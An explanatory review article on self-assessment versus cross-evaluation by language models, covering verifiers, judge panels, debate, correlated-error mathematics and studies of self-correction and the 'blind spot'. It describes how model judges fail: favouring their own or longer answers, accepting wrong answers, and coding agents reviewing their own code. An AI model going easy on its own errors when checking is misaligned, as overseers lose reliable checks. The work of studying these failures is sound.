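# Self-assessment and cross-evaluation: do language models judge outputs more reliably when they check each other?

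## What self-assessment and cross-evaluation are, and how they are done

In self-assessment, a language model judges its own output, while in cross-evaluation a different language model judges it. The model that produced the output is called the generator, or the solver when the output answers a problem. The checking model is called a verifier if it returns a verdict on whether an answer is correct, a reviewer if it lists the errors it finds, and a judge if it returns a score or a ranking. The same model can fill any of these roles.

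The case for cross-evaluation rests on an analogy with human institutions. As Song (2026) puts it in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, peer review and independent auditing are useful because the checker does not share the biases that shaped the original work. Whether the analogy holds for language models is an open question, since models from different developers may still make the same mistakes (correlated errors). It is also hard to test, because switching from one model to another tends to change much else about the check.

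### Why models check models

People cannot read everything that models now write, and software is the clearest case. According to figures for Meta relayed in *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), the amount of code in each human-submitted change rose by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. In addition, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, although the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated code review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code writer and code reviewer in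 OpenAI's coding product Codex as the same underlying model with different tasks. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records, with four scores for each response. This required more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for a panel of doctors, so three other models did the grading. The researchers compared these models' scores with 300 expert scores and found generally good agreement, though the models were stricter. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, recommend using model graders to replace or supplement non-expert human graders in large evaluations of this kind.

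Developers also use model verdicts in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that earned more. OpenAI offers developers "model graders", in which a separate model supplies that reward. The documentation of Thinking Machines, another AI company, gives a simple example in which a model answers 233 + 100 and a grader model checks whether the answer is 333. The grader can have an advantage over the model it grades. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, the judge has source material that the model in training never sees. The best balance between missed errors and false alarms (reports of errors that are not errors) depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues let their training-time checks raise many false alarms in order to miss few errors. They tuned the reviewer they shipped to customers to raise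 fewer false alarms at the risk of missing more errors, because developers stop reading a tool that is often wrong.

### Origins

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between models in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers to check solutions to maths word problems. Most of the other basic methods date from 2022 to 2024. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, showed that a model could give an informative estimate of the probability that its own answer was correct. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model draft, criticise and revise in a loop. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of strong models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the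 experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The study also found that judges favoured longer answers and answers in certain positions. They may also have favoured their own answers, but there was too little data to tell. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced one large judge with a panel of three smaller models, at about a seventh of the cost.

The models in those studies are obsolete, but researchers still use the methods and some of the test data. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 judge models from nine providers, describes the 2023 MT-Bench comparisons as the most widely used benchmark for judges. The biases also persist. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three in judges that read images as well as text.

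### Seven checks on one wrong answer

Suppose a shop raises the price of an $80 coat by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. A model is asked for the final price and replies that the rise and the cut are both 25%, so they cancel out and the coat costs $80. The correct answer is $75, because the rise takes the price to $100 and the cut then removes a quarter of that.

The lightest check is a confidence score. The evaluator is given the question and the proposed answer and returns a probability that the answer is correct, which the Anthropic researchers called P(True), without changing the answer. A program then compares the score with a threshold. If the coat answer gets 0.35 and the threshold is 0.6, the program withholds the answer or passes it to a person. Ideally the score is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right. Even a badly calibrated score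 is useful if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, but models differ widely in how well their scores do this. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which tested small models, Qwen-7B answered science questions and scored its own answers. Among the 80% of answers with the highest scores, 27% were wrong; among the top half, 12% were. For Phi-2, on questions that play on popular misconceptions, the corresponding error rates were 49% and 43%, so its score did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

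A verifier sees the same material, usually with the working, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". If it marks the wrong $80 answer "incorrect", the program discards the answer and the generator tries again. If it marks the answer "correct", the user gets a wrong price, an error called a false acceptance. A verifier from the Llama 3 family could check its own solutions, those of a smaller Llama 3 model, or those of a model from another family such as Qwen2.5. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls these self-verification, intra-family verification and cross-family verification. Intra-family verification counts as cross-evaluation here, even though the two models may share much of their training. The pairing could matter a good deal if a model tends to overlook the kind of mistake it makes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, all six verifiers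 accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

A comparison needs two candidates, say the $80 answer and another attempt that reached $75. The judge sees the question and both answers, and returns a winner or a tie. The program then keeps the winner or, when the aim is to rank models, credits the model that wrote it. Because judges are sensitive to order, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent result after the swap in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. Unlike a verdict, a comparison can't show that both answers are wrong. If both candidates had reached $80, the judge could still have preferred the one with the clearer explanation. A judge can also grade a single answer, for instance from 1 to 10, with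 or without a reference solution.

With a written critique the answer itself can change. The reviewer sees the question and the draft and returns a list of problems, here perhaps that the 25% cut applies to $100 and not to $80. The generator then receives the question, the draft and the critique, and writes a new answer. Madaan and colleagues ran this as a loop within one model. With *M* for the model, *x* for the question, *y*ₜ for the draft at round *t*, and *p* for the instructions at each step, the loop is:

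feedbackₜ = *M*(*p*_feedback, *x*, *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*p*_refine, *x*, *y*₀, feedback₀, …, *y*ₜ, feedbackₜ)

Each revision draws on all the earlier drafts and comments, and the loop stops after at most four rounds, or earlier if the feedback indicates that the work is done. The method depends on the feedback finding the error. On school-level maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and its score moved from 74.8% to 75.0%. A critique can also do harm, since a false alarm about a correct answer can lead the generator to make it wrong. Trębacz and colleagues base the decision to show a comment on the probability that it is right times the cost it would save, minus the cost of having a person check it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm.

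Majority voting over samples, also known as self-consistency, uses no evaluator. The same model answers the coat question several times, with some randomness in its wording and reasoning, and a program returns the most frequent result. If five attempts give $75, $80, $75, $75 and $80, the user gets $75. If the cancelling-out mistake is the more common outcome, the program returns the wrong answer. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined ten attempts per task by Claude Opus 4.8 on professional work in banking, law and consulting. Where all ten agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Where they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most frequent value was right in only 47%. Voting is useful mainly as a baseline for comparing self-assessment and cross-evaluation, because it shows how much extra computation can improve results when no model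 checks anything.

A panel of judges also votes, but on verdicts. Each judge sees the question, the answer, and sometimes a reference answer, but not the other judges' verdicts. Verga and colleagues used judges from three model families. They took the majority when the verdicts were "correct" or "incorrect" and the average when they were scores from 1 to 5. If two of three judges mark the $80 answer as incorrect, a majority rule rejects it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses a stricter rule for database code and accepts an output only if every judge does. Under this rule, adding a judge can only lower the number of false acceptances, but the panel may also reject more good answers.

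In a debate, one model argues for $80 and another for $75, each replying to the other, and a judge reads the transcript and picks the final answer. The exchange is meant to make flaws easier for the judge to see, because an opponent points them out. However, the judge's biases can still affect the result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo as judge favoured longer arguments, which made it hard to tell at first whether a change to the debate had helped or had only made the arguments longer. In other designs there is no judge, and several models answer, read one another's answers, revise, and then vote. Such a debate includes a vote and many extra model calls, and either could account for an improvement on its own.

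### What changes along with the model

Suppose the user asks model A, which priced the coat, "Is that right?" in the same chat, and A confirms its answer. The user then opens a chat with model B, pastes in the question and the figure of $80, and asks B to solve the problem and check the answer. B replies that the coat costs $75. The two checks differed in at least six ways, so this result alone doesn't show that a different model catches what the original model misses.

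| What differed | Check by A | Check by B | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A's | B's | This is the factor under study |
| Strength | A's skill at such problems | Possibly greater | Pick a B that solves and checks such problems as well as A |
| Context | The whole conversation | A new chat | Open a new chat for A as well |
| Information | Question, faulty reasoning and answer | Question and answer | Give both the same text |
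| Prompt | "Is that right?" | "Solve the problem and check the answer" | Use the same wording |
| Computation | A one-line reply | A page of working | Set the same budget of tokens or calls |

Every row except the first describes a confound, something that changes along with the factor under study and could explain the result instead. These alternative explanations are plausible. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the ordinary prompt it did so in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and was then shown its solution as a reference. The test was tiny and the model is long out of date, but the weights were the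 same in all three conditions, so a change of model can't explain the difference.

Larger and more recent studies have had similar results. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Zhang and colleagues list four advantages that a verifier can have over a generator with identical weights: several attempts to compare, a narrower task, evidence looked up for a specific claim, and a set of checking procedures, which people can write or the model can learn from past failures. A system that combined all four, using procedures written by people, beat a single attempt on five sets of office and coding tasks. The average gain was 6.2 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash was both generator and verifier, and 6.4 when Claude Opus 4.8 was. If the verifier had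 been a different model, a careless reader might have credited the whole gain to that model.

Researchers usually separate such factors with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a system to see how the result changes. In the coat example, the natural ablation is to have A do the check in B's place under the same conditions, in a new chat with the same pasted text, instruction and budget. If A catches as many errors as B did over many problems, the second model was unnecessary. If A catches fewer, the difference came from B's weights or its strength, and separating those two requires another comparison, using a different model in B's place that is no stronger than A.

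In an early example from *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues kept the loop of repeated rewriting but removed the feedback. On a task of inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 with a single attempt, 56.4 with the full method, and 48.0 when it rewrote without feedback, so rewriting alone produced 6.4 of the 14.8 points gained. On another task, reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with feedback and zero without it. The value of a component can therefore vary greatly between tasks, and an ablation on one task is weak evidence about another.

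A reviewer's strength is harder to control for than its context or prompt, because changing the model may also change its ability. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by using one model throughout, and note that a stronger verifier would have mixed the effect of their method with the gap in capability. Song had Claude and three other models review Claude's work. Some of the other models received the same text as Claude did in a fresh session, which removes one confound. But the reviewers still differed in capability and system instructions, and Song concludes that none of the comparisons isolates the effect of using a different model. Studies that use only one model can also be confounded. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared Claude's reviews in a fresh session with its reviews in the session where it had written the work, but the fresh session also lacked the original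 request.

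## What probability theory predicts about a second judge

Part of the benefit of a second check can be calculated from how often each checker is wrong and how often both are wrong about the same things. The calculation doesn't depend on which model does the checking, so switching models can help only by changing one of these rates.

### One verifier

Suppose a solver answers many questions and a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Write *p* for the share of answers that are correct, *t* for the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts (its true acceptance rate), and *f* for the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its false acceptance rate). Then a share *pt* of all answers is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and accepted. The verifier's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

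precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Verifier gain, the measure that *When Does Verification Pay Off?* introduced, is the precision minus *p*. A little algebra gives:

gain = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*) / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The gain is zero if the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong ones more often.

Take a solver that is right 60% of the time, and two verifiers. Verifier A is lenient and accepts 90% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. Verifier B is strict and accepts 70% and 10%. For every 100 answers, the results are:

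| | Verifier A (lenient) | Verifier B (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 60 | 54 | 42 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 84% | 78% |
| Precision | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| Verifier gain | 24.4 points | 31.3 points |
| Attempts per accepted answer | 1.56 | 2.17 |

A gives the right verdict more often, yet B produces the larger gain, because rejecting a correct answer only leads to another attempt, while accepting a wrong one ends the search. However, B's precision requires more sampling. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected number of attempts is one divided by the acceptance rate. That is 1/0.64 for A and 1/0.46 for B, so B needs about 39% more answers and verifier calls.

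When attempts are scarce, the lenient verifier can be the better choice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a program that gives up after *N* attempts and counts as a failure if the verifier has accepted nothing. With *s* for the acceptance rate, the probability that it returns a correct answer is:

precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

With a single attempt, the program returns a correct answer 54% of the time with A and 42% with B. B overtakes A only at the fourth attempt, 83.5% to 83.0%, and by the tenth it leads 91.1% to 84.4%. Verifier gain assumes unlimited attempts, so it overstates the benefit of strict verifiers in any system that allows only a few.

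The gain also depends on the solver. If the solver were right 90% of the time, B's gain would drop from 31 points to 8 with no change in B. So if a study pairs its verifiers with solvers of different accuracy, a verifier's gain doesn't directly measure its quality.

A and B could even be the same model with two different thresholds on its confidence score. Raising the threshold lowers both *t* and *f*, and the resulting pairs trace the verifier's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a given question, the accuracy of resampling depends only on this curve and the solver's accuracy. The rates of A and B fit on one curve, so if researchers replaced A with a different model, saw the gain rise by 7 points and credited the new model, a higher threshold on the old model might have produced the same rise. A fair comparison sets the thresholds so that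 both verifiers accept the same share of answers, or compares the whole curves. The number of attempts also matters. When a small Qwen3 model solved school-level maths problems, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few attempts but clearly different accuracy with many.

These formulas are exact for one question, or for a set of equally hard ones. Suppose instead that the solver averages 60% on a test because it always gets one half right and gets the other half right 20% of the time. In a single round of answers, B's precision is still 91.3%. But a program that resamples until B accepts an answer will eventually return one for every question, and B's precision on the hard half is only 64%. Overall, 82% of the returned answers are correct, a gain of 22 points instead of 31. Real test sets are uneven in this way. Iyengar cites Llama-3-8B, which solved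 an average problem on a maths benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, which usually left no correct answer for a verifier to select.

### Two reviewers

For reviewers, the natural measure is coverage: the share of errors that at least one reviewer reports. Suppose each of two reviewers catches a share *c* of the errors, and their catches have a correlation of *ρ*. The correlation is 0 if knowing that one reviewer caught an error tells nothing about whether the other did, and 1 if both catch exactly the same errors. The probability that both catch a given error is *c*² + *ρc*(1 − *c*). Subtracting this overlap from 2*c* gives:

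coverage = *c* + (1 − *ρ*)*c*(1 − *c*)

Suppose two reviewers each catch 40% of errors. If their catches are independent, the second finds 40% of the errors the first missed, and together they catch 64%. If their catches have a correlation of 0.5, the second finds 20% of the missed errors, and together they catch 52%. At a correlation of 0.8, these figures fall to 8% and about 45%.

The added term is positive unless the correlation is exactly 1. A second pass therefore adds coverage even when the same model makes it, as long as randomness in the model's output causes it to miss different errors each time. A different model adds more than a repeat pass only if its misses overlap less with the first model's misses than the first model's misses overlap between passes. Suppose two passes by one model correlate at 0.8, while a pass by that model and a pass by an equally good second model correlate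 at 0.5. Adding the second model raises coverage from 40% to 52%, but running the first model again would have added about 5 of those 12 points. If an experiment compares two models with a single pass by one model, all 12 points will appear to come from the change of model.

A stronger second reviewer can help a pair catch as many errors as a more independent one would. If one reviewer catches 40% of errors, the other catches 60%, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the pair catches 64%, the same as two independent reviewers who each catch 40%. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to measure each reviewer on its own as well as the pair.

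Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers did not learn from each other or from the same data. Software engineers found this when they built systems from several versions of a program, hoping the versions would not fail together. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues describe an early result that even versions that teams develop independently should not be expected to fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. They apply closely related mathematics to combinations of fault-finding methods, where the outcome depends on how good each method is and on the dependence between them.

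To reproduce the effect with two reviewers, suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching any easy error and a 10% chance of catching any hard one, independently of the other reviewer. Each catches 40% of all errors on average, but together they catch only 55%, because both tend to miss the hard ones. Across all errors, their catches have a correlation of 0.38.

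Now suppose that the errors that are hard for one reviewer are easy for the other. The correlation is then negative, and coverage rises to 73%, above the 64% for independent reviewers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes this possibility for programs whose teams had to use different languages or testing techniques. What is difficult with one method may be easy with another, in which case the combined system can be more reliable than if the programs' failures were independent. The same reasoning is the best theoretical case for using reviewers from different model families, but it depends on the models having different weaknesses, which coming from different developers does not guarantee.

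Combining two reviewers' lists of objections also combines their false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of correct passages, the combined list includes 19% of them when the false alarms are independent, and 14.5% when they correlate at 0.5. Less correlated reviewers therefore find more errors but also raise more false alarms. Keeping only the objections that both reviewers raise removes most of the false alarms, but it also cuts the share of errors that two independent reviewers catch from 64% to 16%.

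### Many judges

The hope that a large panel will be reliable goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In its simplest form, each judge chooses between two options, one of which is correct. The judges are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the (odd) number of judges grows. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. With nine such judges, the probability is about 90%.

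Majority voting can reduce accuracy when judges are weak or unequally competent. If three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 35% of the time. If one judge is instead right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the vote is right 79% of the time, so the user would do better to ask the best judge alone.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. In most model panels, no judge sees the others' verdicts, but this does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes that do not influence one another can still correlate because they have common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at a problem. With language models, candidates for common causes include overlapping training data and a misleading feature of the answer under review, such as a fluent but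 faulty argument.

Common causes of error can limit a panel's accuracy. Suppose that 90% of questions are straightforward, and each judge is right on them 75% of the time. The other 10% are misleading, and each judge is right on those only 25% of the time. Each judge's average accuracy is still 70%, but a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong majority on the misleading questions. Nine judges get 86% right, instead of the 90% they would get if each had a 70% chance of being right on every question. No panel of any size can exceed 90%, the share of questions that are not misleading.

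When the panel votes on whether to accept an answer, extra judges can even lower precision. Suppose that 30% of a solver's wrong answers are plausible, and that each verifier accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and a plausible wrong answer 70% of the time, but never accepts an implausible one. With the 60% solver, one verifier has a precision of 87%. A majority vote of a very large number of such verifiers accepts almost all correct answers and almost all plausible wrong ones, and precision falls to 83%. According to Iyengar, voting lowers the precision attainable with unlimited attempts exactly when it multiplies the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate. In the example, the factors are 1.43 and 1.11. Voting by real judges met this condition on one set of maths problems but not on a set of science questions.

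A simple formula converts correlation into an effective number of judges. If *k* judges have errors of equal variance, and every pair correlates at *ρ*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k* times the variance for one judge. For *n* independent judges it is 1/*n* times that variance. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to panels of language models, using the mean correlation over all pairs of judges as *ρ*. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches an upper limit of 1/*ρ*.

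| Mean correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.67 |

At a correlation of 0.4, a hundred judges carry less information than three independent ones. For a panel of three judges at that correlation, halving the correlation to 0.2 adds as much information as tripling the panel to nine. The general idea applies beyond models. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived upper limits on its precision.

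Kohli notes that the formula for the effective number assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs of judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula describes the averaging of standardised errors, and applies directly to raw errors only if the judges' errors have equal variances. Because it concerns averages, it does not by itself give the accuracy of a majority vote. It also leaves out any bias that is constant across items. If every judge scores every answer one point too high, their average is also one point too high, whatever the correlation.

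### A judge no better than the model it judges

Instead of adding judges, researchers can check some of a judge's verdicts against correct labels and adjust for its errors. Suppose a judge marks 80% of a model's 10,000 answers as correct. Experts label a random 200 of those answers, and on these the judge's figure is 9 percentage points lower than the experts'. Adding the 9 points back gives an estimate of 89%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The corrected estimate is right on average, but the correction is based on 200 labels, and more verdicts from the judge can't make that correction more certain.

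In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that such a method can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They also proved that *r*² is at most one half, which limits the factor to 2, if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model under evaluation is right. Under these conditions, 200 expert labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge give an estimate no more precise than 400 expert labels alone.

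An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. In the best case for the method, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers. Its ten mistakes are then correct answers that it rejected, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here *r*² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. Because wrong answers are rare in this setting, a judge can look accurate while giving little information about which answers are wrong. A judge that accepted 90% of answers at random would grade 82% correctly and have no bias on average, but it would not reduce the number of labels needed.

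The theorem assumes that both the truth and the verdicts are binary, that experts label a random sample of the answers, and that the method gives an unbiased estimate without modelling how errors depend on the question. Comparing the judge's agreement rate with the model's score also makes most sense when judging is about as hard as answering. Dorner and colleagues relax some of these conditions and find that, for prediction-powered inference, the factor of 2 still holds when the judge gives suitably calibrated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. The limit of 2 may also not apply if checking is much easier than answering, which could be the case when the judge has a reference solution or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Drawing the expert labels separately from different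 groups of questions might also exceed the limit, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely improved efficiency by more than a factor of 2 at the frontier.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the factor for binary verdicts stayed below 2, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The models are old, but the theorem does not depend on which models are involved. It applies whether the judge comes from the same family or from another developer, so cross-evaluation by itself does not avoid it.

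A weaker judge can reverse a ranking if its scores aren't corrected. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and grades other models against its own answers. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model Y gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks each model down wherever the model is right and the judge is wrong, so X scores 95 and Y scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

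### The correlations that theory can't supply

The results on reviewers and panels take correlations as inputs, but the mathematics doesn't determine how large those correlations are for language models. Software engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to combine diverse programs. *Modeling software design diversity*, a survey of that work, concludes that failures can't be assumed to be independent, and that assessing their actual dependence is necessary but hard. For language models, assessing it requires questions with known answers, a record of which ones each judge gets wrong, and enough errors to compare.

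We also need to measure whether judges' errors are less correlated between model families than within them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reported correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. If those values held for whole panels, the Kish ceiling would be 1.9 effective judges for a panel from one family and 2.9 for a panel from several.

A lower correlation does not always mean a second judge adds anything, though. Suppose one judge is wrong on 10% of items, and another is wrong on those items and a further 20%. Their errors correlate at only 0.51, because their error rates differ, yet the weaker judge never corrects the stronger one. A more direct measure is how often the second judge is right on the items the first gets wrong. Iyengar proves a similar condition for solvers: replacing some of one solver's attempts with another's helps only if the second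 solver does better on the tasks the first still fails. For cross-evaluation, the corresponding test is whether a different model catches more of the first model's missed errors than the first model would catch on another pass.

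## Experiments in which a model checks its own work

A second model is worth using only if it catches errors that the first model would miss when rechecking its own work. How well the first model rechecks its work depends on how the user asks, where the text appears in the conversation, and how the developer trained the model.

### The 2023 result and what has changed

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises an answer with no outside information about whether it was right. The model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, then answered again with the feedback in view. Accuracy never rose above that of the first attempt and usually fell.

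| Model | Maths, first attempt | Maths, after two reviews | Common sense, first attempt | Common sense, after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so the small drops for GPT-4-Turbo amount to two or three answers. The large drops came from models judging right answers to be wrong and changing them. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. After one review, Llama-2 scored 43.5% in maths when the prompt asked for "any serious problems" and 58.0% when it asked the model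 to verify the answer and explain.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, and Huang and colleagues traced several of these gains to the experimental design. Some experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change an answer that was already right. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense test this way, but the questions have five options, and replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would have reached about 88%. In another case the first prompt was incomplete. Madaan and colleagues had asked for text using 20 to 30 given words without clearly stating that all of them had to appear, and reported a score of 67.0 after self-correction. A first prompt that clearly stated this requirement scored 81.8 without correction, and a round of self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

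These figures describe models from 2023 and don't set a limit on current ones. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and many of these models check their work along the way unprompted. More recent evidence is mildly positive even for small models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) had small models write hints for themselves and try again, and found an average accuracy gain of 4.4%. The hints were often too general or contradictory, and models trained for reasoning gained no more than ordinary ones. The lessons from 2023 that still apply are mostly about method. A test of self-correction has to count the right answers that the model abandons and give the first attempt a fair prompt.

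### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot recognise the error or because nothing prompted it to look. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own turn. In one version of the coat example, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer of $80, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the experimenter writes the $80 answer into the model's turn as if the model had produced it. The model then continues from there. The two versions use the same wording and differ only in the position of the marker that assigns the answer to the user or the model.

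Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as the proportion of the model's correcting ability that disappears when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means the error's location makes no difference, and a blind spot of 100% means the model corrects the error only when it comes from the user. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Few commercial services let users write the beginning of a model's reply, so Tsui could test only two commercial models, both now old. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own reply.

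Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| Test set | Error in model's turn | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| 1,313 school-level maths problems | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

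The weights are the same within each row. On the school-level problems, moving the text from one turn to another raised accuracy by 70 points. If a researcher let model A continue from its own error and gave model B the same error in a message, B would appear to be a far better checker even if A and B were the same model. This is also one argument for fresh-context review, since pasting work into a new session turns it into outside input. Song expected that to remove the blind spot's trigger but did not test this.

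The 64.5% figure measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted, so it may not apply to ordinary self-assessment, where the user's request for a check already gives the model a reason to look again. Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the benchmark can't show whether "Wait" leads models to abandon right answers, which is how the models tested by Huang and colleagues lost accuracy.

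Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than a model's own. Tsui presented small models with errors they had made and left uncorrected, this time as a user's text. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch, because a model may miss the rest for lack of either knowledge or prompting. But the test had no control in which the models took a second look without the errors being moved into a user's text, so some of the corrections might have come from any second pass. The effect of location on naturally occurring errors is therefore probably real, but its size is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

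### Why the location matters

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the median example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets of worked reasoning from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such reasoning examples, almost all unrelated to maths, cut its blind spot on the benchmark by 76.0%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn.

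Another experiment changed the model's internal activity but not the text. Tsui calculated the average difference in activity between the two versions of the test, then subtracted it while the model was processing an error in its own turn. For Llama-3.1-8B on the school-level problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Placing the error in the user's message gave 65.2%, so this difference accounts for only part of the gap. The word "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it apparently works in some other way. Tsui tested the mechanism in only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

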